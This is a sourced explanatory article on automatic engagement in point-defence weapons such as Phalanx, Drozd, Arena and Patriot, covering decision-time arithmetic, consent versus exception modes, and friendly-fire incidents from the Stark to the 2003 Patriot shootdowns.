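# Automatic engagement in counter-rocket, counter-mortar and vehicle active protection systems

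## What automatic engagement means, and how many seconds there are to decide

In automatic engagement, a weapon selects a target and fires at it without a person approving that shot. Most weapons that can do this shoot down rockets, shells, missiles and drones already heading for a ship, a base or a vehicle. Point defence is the military term for protecting one such place or vehicle. On land, counter-rocket, artillery and mortar systems (C-RAM) protect bases with sensors, warning sirens and guns or missiles. Active protection systems (APS) on tanks and other armoured vehicles destroy or damage an incoming rocket or missile just before it hits. Israel's Iron Dome uses guided interceptor missiles to do a similar job over a larger area, such as a town.

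Some of these systems can fire without an operator's approval, some cannot, and many can do either, depending on the mode selected. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counted 154 systems that automated at least part of targeting as of 2017. Of these, 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement, mostly systems that defend ships, ground installations or vehicles against projectiles. Another 50 only provided advice to an operator, who decided whether to fire. For 31 more, mostly air defence systems, SIPRI could not determine from open sources whether the weapon could fire without approval.

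### From detection to firing

All of these weapons follow roughly the same steps, called the engagement sequence. A radar searches the sky and picks up reflections from a moving object; vehicle systems may also use infrared or ultraviolet sensors. Repeated measurements then give a track, meaning the object's course and speed. A computer then performs threat evaluation, working out whether the object endangers what the weapon protects and ranking the threats if there are several. The weapon fires, and the sensors check whether the target is gone.

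Threat evaluation is, in practice, simple geometry. According to SIPRI, the Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun that defends ships and, in a land version, bases, checks whether an object is coming closer, whether its predicted path ends at the defended point, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust. Ranking threats is equally simple. A close-in gun generally engages the most imminent threat first, while Iron Dome's computer estimates where a rocket will land and whether it warrants an interceptor.

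None of this identifies the object. The computer represents both rockets and aircraft as tracks, and it is largely people who keep it from confusing them, by entering the flight paths of civil and friendly aircraft and marking zones where firing is safe. Larger missile systems also carry "identification friend or foe" equipment, which sends a coded radio query to the aircraft. A correct reply proves that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is inconclusive because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. Close-in guns usually lack this equipment.

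A person can intervene at several points in this sequence. Before any attack, a commander decides whether to switch the weapon on, which mode to use and what limits to set on speeds, directions and zones. Once a track appears, an operator can approve the shot, or watch the computer's choice and stop it. After the shot, the operator can stop the weapon from firing again. Someone who sets the mode in the morning exercises real control over everything the weapon does that day, but without looking at any particular target.

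Under management by consent, the system proposes a shot and fires only if an operator approves, whereas under management by exception it fires unless an operator stops it. Many writers call these a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". SIPRI takes these labels from Human Rights Watch, which adds "out of the loop" for weapons that act without any human input. If the operator does nothing, through overload, doubt or inattention, a system managed by consent lets the rocket through, while one managed by exception fires, even if the track is an airliner.

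### The American categories

Much of the international debate borrows its definitions from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon system designed to let operators step in and end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

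A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, decide when to fire and guide the missile to the target, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. An air defence battery under management by consent can therefore be almost wholly automatic and still count as semi-autonomous. The operator may select several targets at once, but they must form a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a type of target. By that definition, an officer who sets a gun to fire at anything that flies like a mortar bomb has not selected a target, so the gun is autonomous. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes also counts as autonomous, even if its crew always keeps it on manual. However, the Department of Defense exempts certain supervised defensive systems from the extra approval by senior officials that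 other autonomous weapons need.

The categories depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) points out, so an old gun that applies three simple tests can be autonomous while a far more sophisticated missile is not. The primer uses "lethal autonomous weapon systems" to mean weapons with a human out of the loop and contrasts them with supervised weapons, whereas the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous. Under the narrower definition, the primer can state that the United States is not known to have such weapons in its inventory. Under the wider one, any American gun that fires under supervision but without approval would count. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the difference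 between these two official American documents gives that complaint some support.

### The time budget

Whether a person *could* approve each shot is partly a matter of arithmetic. Call the distance at which the sensors first detect the munition D, and the munition's speed v. Call R the last range at which firing still helps: if the munition is closer than R when the weapon fires, the interceptor will reach it too late. Finally, let p be the time the system itself needs to build a track, evaluate it and prepare to fire. The time left for a human decision is then

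T = (D − R) / v − p

The operator has to notice the alert, read it, decide and press the button within T. The formula assumes constant speed and a straight path, which is crude for a mortar bomb on a high arc but good enough to show roughly how long T is.

The shoulder-fired rocket-propelled grenade is the hardest case. *Soviet RPG-7 Antitank Grenade Launcher* (1976), published by the US Army's training command, TRADOC, reports that a small charge launches the grenade at 117 metres per second, and about 11 metres out a rocket motor ignites and accelerates it to a maximum of 294 metres per second. From 100 metres, the flight takes between 0.34 seconds (at top speed all the way) and 0.85 seconds (at launch speed all the way). The true time should be closer to 0.34 seconds because the motor ignites so early.

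*Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (Feickert, 2016) quotes a Congressional Budget Office estimate that uses 300 milliseconds as an example of a vehicle defence system's reaction time. For missile-based air defence, SIPRI gives six seconds from detection to launch for the British Rapier. The table uses both figures, along with the grenade's speeds. **Every other number in it is an assumption**, a round value chosen to be plausible, and readers with better values can put them into the formula.

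| Munition | Speed (m/s) | Detected at (m) | Last useful firing range (m) | System's own time (s) | Time left for a person (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenade fired from 100 m | 117 to 294 | 100 | 10 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Anti-tank missile, detected late | 200 | 400 | 20 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Anti-tank missile, detected at launch | 200 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Mortar bomb | 200 | 3,000 | 500 | 2 | 10.5 |
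| Short-range rocket | 400 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6 | 9 |
| Slow attack drone | 50 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 78 |

The human times used for comparison are also assumptions. They are a quarter of a second for simple reaction, where a person waits for one signal and presses one button; one second for recognition with choice, where the person must identify the signal and pick a response; and three seconds for an operator to read a track on a screen, judge it and approve a launch.

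Nobody has time to approve an engagement against the grenade. At best there is half a second, which is enough only for a reflex, and a reflex adds nothing to what the computer has already worked out. Faster electronics would not solve this, because even with zero processing time the person would have only 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, less than the one second assumed for a choice. The row is also optimistic, since it assumes that the radar detects the grenade the instant it leaves the tube. The Congressional Budget Office, which Feickert quotes at length, warns that buildings, terrain and jamming can delay or prevent detection.

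The same formula gives the distance from which the gunner would have to fire for the crew to have time to approve an interception. If a human choice adds one second to the 300 milliseconds, the grenade covers about 380 metres in that time at its top speed, so a vehicle whose crew had to consent would be open to any shot from closer in. According to TRADOC, under Soviet doctrine the gunner was to hold fire until the tank was about 300 metres away. If approval takes three seconds, the distance grows to some 970 metres, and the grenade destroys itself at about 900. These are upper estimates, because the grenade does not fly at top speed throughout, but the margin is wide. A very quick operator might in principle have time to respond to a grenade fired from far enough away, but the crew cannot choose the distance, and a defence that works only against distant gunners would be of little use in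 a street.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop an RPG-7 launched from at least 30 to 100 metres away. This agrees well with the Army's speeds, since the grenade would travel 35 metres in 0.3 seconds at its launch speed and 88 metres at its top speed. For "a typical antitank missile", the office estimated 400 metres. A missile would have to fly at over 1,300 metres per second to cover that distance in 0.3 seconds, so the estimate presumably allows for something besides reaction time. The office's conclusion that interceptors must launch without human intervention to meet the required timelines does not depend on the 400-metre estimate. SIPRI also found that all 17 vehicle systems in its dataset could run the whole sequence on their own, because the time was too short for authorisation or even supervision.

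Under management by exception, a veto has to fit into the same window as an approval. If half a second is too short to approve an interception, it is also too short to veto one, so a tank crew "on the loop" cannot stop an interceptor that is already leaving its launcher. The crew can switch the system off before the next launch. According to TRADOC, an RPG-7 gunner needs about 14 seconds to reload and aim again, so there may well be time for that if only one gunner is firing. The more important decision comes earlier, because human control over such a weapon consists largely of deciding when it may be on. An interceptor's blast and fragments can injure people near the vehicle, and Feickert notes that forces might have to switch the protection off when infantry or civilians are close by.

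With an anti-tank missile, the crew's time to decide depends on how far away it is detected. These missiles can come from several kilometres away, and if a sensor detected the launch at 2,000 metres, the crew would have nearly ten seconds under the table's assumptions. If the same missile were first detected at 400 metres, they would have 1.6 seconds, enough only for a hurried choice. But the vehicle must also survive grenades, and if the system has to fire at those automatically, there is little reason to require the crew's approval for missiles.

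Whether an operator has time to approve an engagement against mortar bombs, rockets or drones depends on the assumed inputs. About ten seconds is enough for a three-second approval with some to spare, and the drone allows more than a minute, in which an operator could look at a camera picture or telephone someone. But changing one input can remove most or all of that margin. If the radar detects the mortar bomb at 1,500 metres instead of 3,000, the operator has 3 seconds instead of 10.5. If the drone flies low and comes over a ridge 1,500 metres away, the operator has 8 seconds instead of 78. The last step of the engagement sequence, checking whether the first interceptor worked, also takes time. To allow for this check and a second shot if needed, the defence must launch the first interceptor earlier. If this takes five seconds (another assumption), the operator facing the rocket has four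 seconds instead of nine.

Incoming fire is too fast for people to respond to when a tank is attacked at close range. For a base or a town, whether it is too fast depends on the detection range, the speed of the incoming fire and the interceptor's reach.

### When the rockets come all at once

The formula covers one munition at a time. In a saturation attack, more munitions arrive at once than the defence or its operators can handle one by one, so an operator may have ample time for any single rocket but not enough for all of them.

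The fighting between Israel and Palestinian armed groups in May 2021 gives a realistic sense of how many rockets a defence may face at once. Ynetnews' *2 Israelis killed in Ashkelon as 'largest ever' rocket salvo hits south* reported 137 projectiles fired at Ashkelon and Ashdod in five minutes, apparently to overwhelm Iron Dome. The number seems to come from the attackers, since a translated report carried by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, attributes it to Hamas. Joanna van der Merwe, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, put the largest single attack at up to 130 rockets but gave no time span. A defence could face heavier fire than this, because a regular army's artillery fires far faster, according to The Conversation's *Gaza’s enhanced rocket technology challenges Israel’s defences*.

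If 130 rockets arrive in five minutes and each approval is still assumed to take three seconds, one operator needs 390 seconds but has only 300. To keep up, the operator would have to approve a launch every 2.3 seconds without a pause. If the rockets arrive evenly, each one waits about 0.7 seconds longer than the one before it. The nine-second window from the table leaves six seconds for waiting, after three for the approval. The tenth rocket, which arrives some 21 seconds into the attack, already has to wait longer than that. From then on the operator has to skip some rockets to reach others in time, and about 30 of the 130 will not be engaged.

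Rockets in real salvos do not arrive at even intervals, which makes the operator's task harder. If 20 rockets appear together, the operator can decide on only three of them in nine seconds, even if the following minutes are quiet.

Unlike the grenade's half-second, the queue can be managed. Two operators would need 195 seconds each, which fits within the limit on average but not at the peaks. Iron Dome's computer sets aside rockets headed for open ground, and if half of the 130 were in that group (again an assumption), one operator would be back within the limit. An operator might also approve a whole salvo with one decision. Under the American definitions, this could still count as selecting a specific group of targets, as long as the approval covered only that salvo and not all rockets until further notice. But nobody would check each track, so an aircraft that the computer had wrongly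 included in the salvo would be approved as a target along with the rockets.

A rocket can land for reasons other than a slow operator. Ashkelon and Ashdod took more than ten direct hits in that barrage, but a mass launch can succeed even against a defence with no operator. The South China Morning Post's *Israel's Iron Dome put to test by large-scale Gaza rocket attacks* (2021), a Reuters report, described the tactic as exploiting the defence's statistical failure rate. Some interceptors always miss, so more rockets mean more hits. Van der Merwe adds that some rockets' flights are too short for interception. Removing the operator eliminates the queue but solves neither of these problems.

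## The first automatic defences at sea and on tanks, 1970s to 1990s

Navies turned to automatic point defence after 21 October 1967, when two small Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* off Port Said with Soviet-designed Styx missiles. SIPRI traces automatic air defence back to the Mark 56, an American system of the Second World War. But before the sinking, fleets had prepared mainly for piloted aircraft, according to an article by a former US Navy sailor on the enthusiasts' website NavWeaps. Anti-ship missiles were smaller and flew low, and even a country with a tiny navy could field them.

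Later missiles such as the French Exocet fly just above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides them from the ship's radar until they cross its horizon. If the radar stands 15 metres above the water and the missile flies at 3 metres (both assumptions), the usual formula for the radar horizon gives a first sighting at about 23 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, the missile covers that distance in 77 seconds, and the crew may need much of that time to identify it.

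The US Navy pursued both a short-range missile and a gun. For the gun, General Dynamics automated the Army's six-barrelled Vulcan anti-aircraft cannon. The prototype, named Phalanx, went aboard the USS *King* in 1973. NavWeaps reports that in another test the Navy fired several kinds of missiles at a retired destroyer, and a Phalanx on board shot them all down. In trials on the USS *Bigelow* in 1977, the gun detected small missile-like targets against the background of nearby islands and through heavy jamming. Production began in 1978 with 23 systems for the US Navy and 14 for foreign buyers, according to a Navy fact sheet republished by the US Department of Defense. The aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* received the first production guns in 1980.

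### How Phalanx chooses a target and corrects its aim

Phalanx combines its radars, computer and gun on one mount, and needs little from the ship except electricity, cooling water and heading data. The upper antenna searches for targets, turning 90 times a minute so that it sweeps every direction once in two-thirds of a second. The lower antenna tracks a single target and measures its speed from the change in frequency of the echo. According to NavWeaps, the search radar typically picks up a missile at 10 nautical miles, the tracking radar locks on at about 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2.

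Between detection and lock-on, the software applies the three tests described in the previous section, on direction, path and speed. NavWeaps describes the path test more broadly than SIPRI does, as checking whether the object could manoeuvre to hit the ship, not just whether its present path leads there. SIPRI based its account of these tests on the NavWeaps article, so the two accounts are not independent.

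A friendly jet flying towards the ship can pass all three tests. A speed threshold would not reliably distinguish it from an Exocet, because both fly somewhat below the speed of sound. The jet's transponder would not help either, since Phalanx does not recognise its replies.

Once the gun is firing, the tracking radar follows both the target and the outgoing rounds. The computer measures the angle by which the rounds are missing and moves the gun to correct it. This process, known as closed-loop spotting, compensates for wind, wear and small alignment errors that would make a single calculated shot miss. Martin's (2007) slides for the manufacturer Raytheon, *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars*, show the gun opening fire, then the first rounds reaching the target, the radar measuring the miss, and the first corrected round following.

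NavWeaps claims that the third round is usually on target, but the correction can hardly be the reason. A round leaves the muzzle at 1,113 metres per second and takes more than a second to reach the gun's effective range of 1,490 metres. In that time the early version of the gun, firing 3,000 rounds a minute, has fired over sixty more. Correction therefore works on a long burst, which uses a lot of ammunition. The early magazine held 990 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of fire. Reloading took 10 to 30 minutes, so a gun that fires at the wrong object may have too little ammunition left when a real threat arrives.

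The gun stops firing when the target vanishes from the radar or abruptly changes speed and course as it breaks up. It can then turn to the next of up to six threats. Its naval rounds contain no explosive, only a dense metal core that has to set off the warhead or tear open the body of the missile. Rounds that miss can travel up to about 5,500 metres, more than three times the effective range.

### Who switches it to automatic

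A US Navy training manual reproduced by Integrated Publishing describes two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer picks the target, fires, and determines whether the target is destroyed. In manual mode, it does everything up to a "recommend fire" signal, and the operator fires the gun. The first is management by exception and the second is management by consent. The operator works from a panel in the combat information centre, where the crew watches the radars, and can break off an engagement with a manual override.

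In theory, an operator who is already watching the panel has time to consent to engaging a subsonic missile. At 300 metres per second, the missile takes 16 to 19 seconds to fly from the 5-mile point to the 2-mile point, depending on whether NavWeaps means statute or nautical miles. A missile at twice the speed of sound would take seven or eight seconds.

A commander decides when to activate the gun. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally run under management by exception, because they are the last line of defence. For Aegis, the larger American ship defence system, SIPRI reports that crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. But captains did not always leave Phalanx on automatic when patrolling among civil traffic, as the case of the frigate USS *Stark* shows.

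On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two Exocets and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx system never fired. The captain, Glenn Brindel, said he normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). He also said he could not switch it to automatic in time (Los Angeles Times, *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*). Industry sources disputed his reasoning and pointed out that crews could program the system in either mode.

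The gun may not have been in manual mode. Defence and industry sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that the radar still tracks in manual mode and should sound an alarm, but Brindel said he had received no such warning. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew placed the gun in "standby" at about 21:08, as the Iraqi pilot was firing his second missile. NavWeaps also lists it as in standby. The gun would not have opened fire on its own in either mode.

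Brindel's caution was reasonable, given what Phalanx cannot recognise. But manual mode protects a ship only if the crew notices the attack, and on the *Stark* a lookout's report of an incoming missile never reached the officer directing the weapons. The Navy's investigation blamed serious command deficiencies and found that the combat system could have defended the ship if used properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

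### Drozd and Arena

Soviet engineers built an automatic defence for tanks at about the same time. SIPRI calls their Drozd ("thrush") the first operational active protection system and dates the oldest system in its dataset to 1978. Defense Update's *DROZD Hard-Kill Active Defense System* reports that the Soviet Union first installed Drozd in 1983, on a version of the T-55. According to the Polish magazine Altair, T-55s in Afghanistan carried it from the same year.

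Drozd had a small radar and four launch tubes on each side of the turret, all facing forwards. The radar measured the speed and direction of an approaching object, and the computer ignored anything slower than 70 or faster than 700 metres per second. The lower limit, about 250 kilometres per hour, excluded people, vehicles and thrown objects. The upper limit excluded the solid darts that tanks fire at each other, so Drozd gave no protection against them. Rocket-propelled grenades and most anti-tank missiles fly at speeds well within these limits. Many rifle bullets do too once they have slowed a little in flight, which suggests that the system needed another way to reject them, perhaps by the strength of the radar echo.

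If an object passed, the computer launched a 107-millimetre rocket weighing 19 kilograms, and a time fuze set off its fragmentation charge in front of the tank. Army Guide's *Drozd 2* gives the successor's burst distance as 6 metres from the turret, which a grenade at its top speed crosses in 0.02 seconds.

The crew could change the area Drozd protected by turning the turret. SIPRI gives the protected arc as 60 degrees, while Defense Update assumes 40 degrees for each side's radar and launchers, which would make 80 at most. Both figures leave the tank's sides and rear unprotected. When the crew aimed the gun at one enemy, the protected arc moved with it, leaving the tank exposed to a grenadier on its flank. Drozd-2 was meant to fix this. Army Guide lists 18 tubes covering 20 degrees each, enough for a full circle, and describes the system as ready for production rather than in service. Army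 Guide gives the maximum speed of the threats it could intercept as 500 metres per second, while Altair gives 1,200.

Defense Update says that the charge went off at a safe distance from the tank, but that distance was safe only for people behind armour, not for soldiers walking alongside. The Drozd rocket weighed 19 kilograms, though much of that was motor and casing, while a Soviet F-1 hand grenade weighs about 0.6 kilograms. Tanks most needed the system in towns and broken ground. They also needed infantry close by there, to find grenadiers the crew could not see, so this was where the system most endangered friendly soldiers.

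Arena, a Russian system of the 1990s, covered more of the tank than Drozd. It has a radar on a mast above the turret and a belt of munitions around it. The computer launches the munition best placed to meet the threat, and the munition bursts in the air and sprays fragments downwards. Published descriptions usually give the same speed limits as for Drozd, 70 to 700 metres per second, and a safe distance for infantry of 20 to 30 metres. These figures seem to come from the designers rather than from independent tests. Russia promoted Arena for export but did not fit it across its own tank fleet in the 1990s.

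The danger to infantry may have held these systems back, but its effect is hard to separate from those of cost and the upheaval of the Soviet collapse. The evidence is better for the United States. SIPRI reports that the country pioneered active protection but as of 2017 had never formally acquired a system. According to SIPRI, the military's apparent concerns included the threat to civilians and friendly forces, the very short reaction times and vulnerability to countermeasures.

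### Two accidents with Phalanx

The best-documented case of an early Phalanx firing at the wrong object occurred during the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* was shelling Iraqi positions off Kuwait when a shore battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at it. One fell into the sea, according to *H059.1 Desert Storm Part 2 (February 1991)*, a history by the US Navy's director of naval history (Cox, 2021). The other missed the *Missouri*, possibly because of jamming or decoys, and the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* then shot it down with a Sea Dart missile.

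*TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a US Department of Defense inquiry into exposure to depleted uranium, describes the role of the frigate USS *Jarrett*, which Cox does not mention. During the attack, the *Missouri* launched chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that lure missiles away. The *Jarrett* was two to three miles off the battleship's port side with its Phalanx in automatic engagement mode. The gun "malfunctioned", in the department's word, and fired a quick burst at the chaff. The *Missouri*'s former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. All but one had lost most of their energy and bounced off. The other pierced thin metal and passed through a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

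The gun was thus in automatic mode, its target was a friendly ship's decoy, and the account mentions no order to fire. Human control had ended with the decision to have the gun on automatic, which was understandable with Silkworm missiles in the air. The operator would have had very little time to stop the burst, because the gun fired 50 rounds a second.

The word "malfunctioned" explains little about why the gun fired at the chaff. Chaff drifts with the wind, so it should have failed the speed test by a wide margin. Either the radar or computer misread the cloud's motion, or someone had set the lower speed limit very low. The department introduces the event with "for some reason" and does not say which. Stray rounds could also have hit the *Missouri* without a malfunction, if the gun had been firing at a real missile on the same bearing, because none of the three tests takes account of what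 lies beyond the target. NavWeaps describes software and mechanical stops that keep the gun from hitting its own ship, but these do not protect nearby ships.

Five years later, on 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* used its Phalanx to shoot down an American A-6 Intruder that was towing a target for gunnery practice. The exercise was about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii. Both aviators ejected, and the *Yugiri* rescued them. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that a Japanese navy official at first suspected a mechanical problem. The two countries halted live firing.

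Japan's Defense Agency blamed human error for the downing. It found that the gunnery officer ordered fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain failed to catch the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues* reports that Japan's naval chief also ruled out mechanical failure.

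Whether the gun was in manual mode is less certain. NavWeaps says it was, and attributes this to the review board, but the same article misdates the *Stark* attack by two months. The official finding of an order to fire fits manual mode well but does not prove it, since an officer could also give such an order by releasing the gun to fire automatically. Either way, a person authorised the shooting, so the *Yugiri* incident is a poor example of a machine firing on its own.

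The jet met Phalanx's criteria for a target. *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an Aviation Safety Network entry based on unofficial sources, reports that it was approaching the ship at 340 knots (175 metres per second), with the towed target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it. At that speed the target was 31 to 34 seconds behind the aircraft, so waiting about half a minute would probably have let the jet get clear. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* notes that the skies were clear. The officer's approval could have prevented the accident only if it had drawn on information the gun lacked about where the aircraft was.

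An earlier and far worse case showed that the error can lie with the people who approve firing. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. SIPRI, drawing on research into the crew's decisions, reports that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but officers under stress mistook it for a fighter descending to attack.

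### What navies changed and what they kept

The known responses to these events dealt mostly with disciplining personnel and controlling damage. After the *Stark*, a Navy panel urged better firefighting and damage-control equipment, and Japan announced disciplinary measures against two officers of the *Yugiri*. There is no mention of a change to the gun in the US Department of Defense's account of the *Missouri* incident.

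Phalanx changed mainly to keep up with its targets. After Exocets hit British ships in the Falklands War of 1982, the US Navy tested the gun for a year on the retired destroyer *Stoddard*. Block 1 incorporated the lessons and could search higher and with greater sensitivity. Block 1A could track missiles through sharp manoeuvres. Block 1B, which first went to sea in 1999, added an infrared camera so that the gun could engage small boats and helicopters.

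The camera also shows operators what they are about to shoot, and Martin lists visual identification among its uses. It might have helped the *Yugiri*'s crew. It would probably have made no difference on the *Jarrett*, because an operator who is not asked for approval has no reason to look before the burst begins. Martin's slides also list programmable no-fire sectors as a requirement for defending sites on land, where the Army had by then adopted Phalanx. A no-fire sector around the *Missouri* would have prevented the stray rounds, but it would also have left a gap in the *Jarrett*'s own defence.

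Martin still offered both "man-in-the-loop" and autonomous operation in 2007, so the crew could choose automatic fire. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, written for the Navy's weapons centre at Dahlgren, Kunstmann (2025) describes close-in weapons as built to respond automatically, faster than a person can react, and as the fleet's standard point defence.

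## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the limits of human supervision

A Phalanx operator has only seconds to stop the gun, so accidents at sea are weak evidence of how well people supervise an automatic weapon when they have more time. Patriot, an American air defence missile system, provides better evidence because its crew may have a minute to decide whether to fire. It protects a wide area rather than one ship or vehicle, and each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the operators. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard.

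*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic firing mode, which is management by consent, and an automatic mode, which is management by exception. The operator can also abort a missile after launch.

### The Tornado, 23 March

The fullest public account of the first loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. At 02:48 local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The crew's screen showed such a missile coming directly at them. The battery sent an identification query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence,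 as their rules of engagement allowed. Their missile struck the Tornado at about 5,500 metres.

The computer's criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. Identification also failed. The battery could send encrypted queries, but the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though the simpler query would also have gone unanswered if the power failure had disabled all of the Tornado's identification equipment.

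The crew also knew little about the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, which refers to the lack of direct links to headquarters and not to whether the launch was automatic.

It remains uncertain which mode the battery was in. The inquiry says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests management by consent. But Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic". If the battery was in automatic mode, the crew had a minute to stop the shot rather than to approve it.

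A minute is much longer than the three seconds assumed earlier for approving a launch, and it might have been enough to ask the neighbouring battery about friendly aircraft. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It also thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

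The American investigation focused more on the aircraft. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the causes.

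### The F/A-18, 2 April

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before the system fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. According to Central Command's account, given in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence coordination centre, which also designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake.

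The tactical director at battalion level then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says that the director only wanted to prepare for a shot, but had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Because of the precaution, the order caused the first available launcher to fire as soon as it was ready, destroying the F/A-18.

Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board's public summary gives the number of seconds the director had. A ballistic missile with a range of 150 kilometres, the limit the United Nations had set for Iraq, takes just under three minutes from launch to impact if one ignores air resistance and the time its motor burns. The director would have had much less time to decide, because the radar must first detect the missile and the interceptor needs time to reach it.

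Accounts differ on what the batteries were tracking. Central Command said that they mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference created a false missile track. In this account, the interceptor, a newer type with its own radar seeker, flew towards the false target, searched for it and found the F/A-18 instead. If so, the launch crew may not have known that they were endangering an aircraft, and an identification query would probably not have helped, because they would have been querying the false track rather than the jet.

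According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software and military accidents, such tracks could arise when neighbouring Patriot radars followed the same aircraft. Their pulses could interfere with each other and produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". Reports of a missile from two batteries would then be poor confirmation that one existed. This explanation is plausible but not settled. One of Ding's sources is an analysis by the physicist Theodore Postol, who called it "an informed guess" in his title.

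An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile after launch, because it believed there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight and argues that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Why the crews trusted the system

In 2004, the general in charge of Patriot training asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question went to Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He led the Army's study of human factors in the shootdowns.

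Hawley reports that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where mistaken identity is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because those engagements were too fast and complex for a person to control each step. The Army came out of the war with great confidence in the system, then cut operators' training and assigned less experienced crews.

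Hawley found that people are bad at monitoring a system that rarely requires them to intervene. Their attention fades over long quiet periods, and operators who rarely control engagements themselves lose both their skill and their sense of the wider situation. When something unusual happens, they are slower to notice and act. The training before 2003 made this worse by concentrating on "rote drills", which operators could perform correctly without understanding when the computer might be wrong. These drills make crews fast, but preventing the Tornado shootdown required an operator to question the symbol on the screen.

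Some of this is Hawley's own recollection, and he had an interest in being proved right because he had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. But the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry also found that operators were trained to trust the software.

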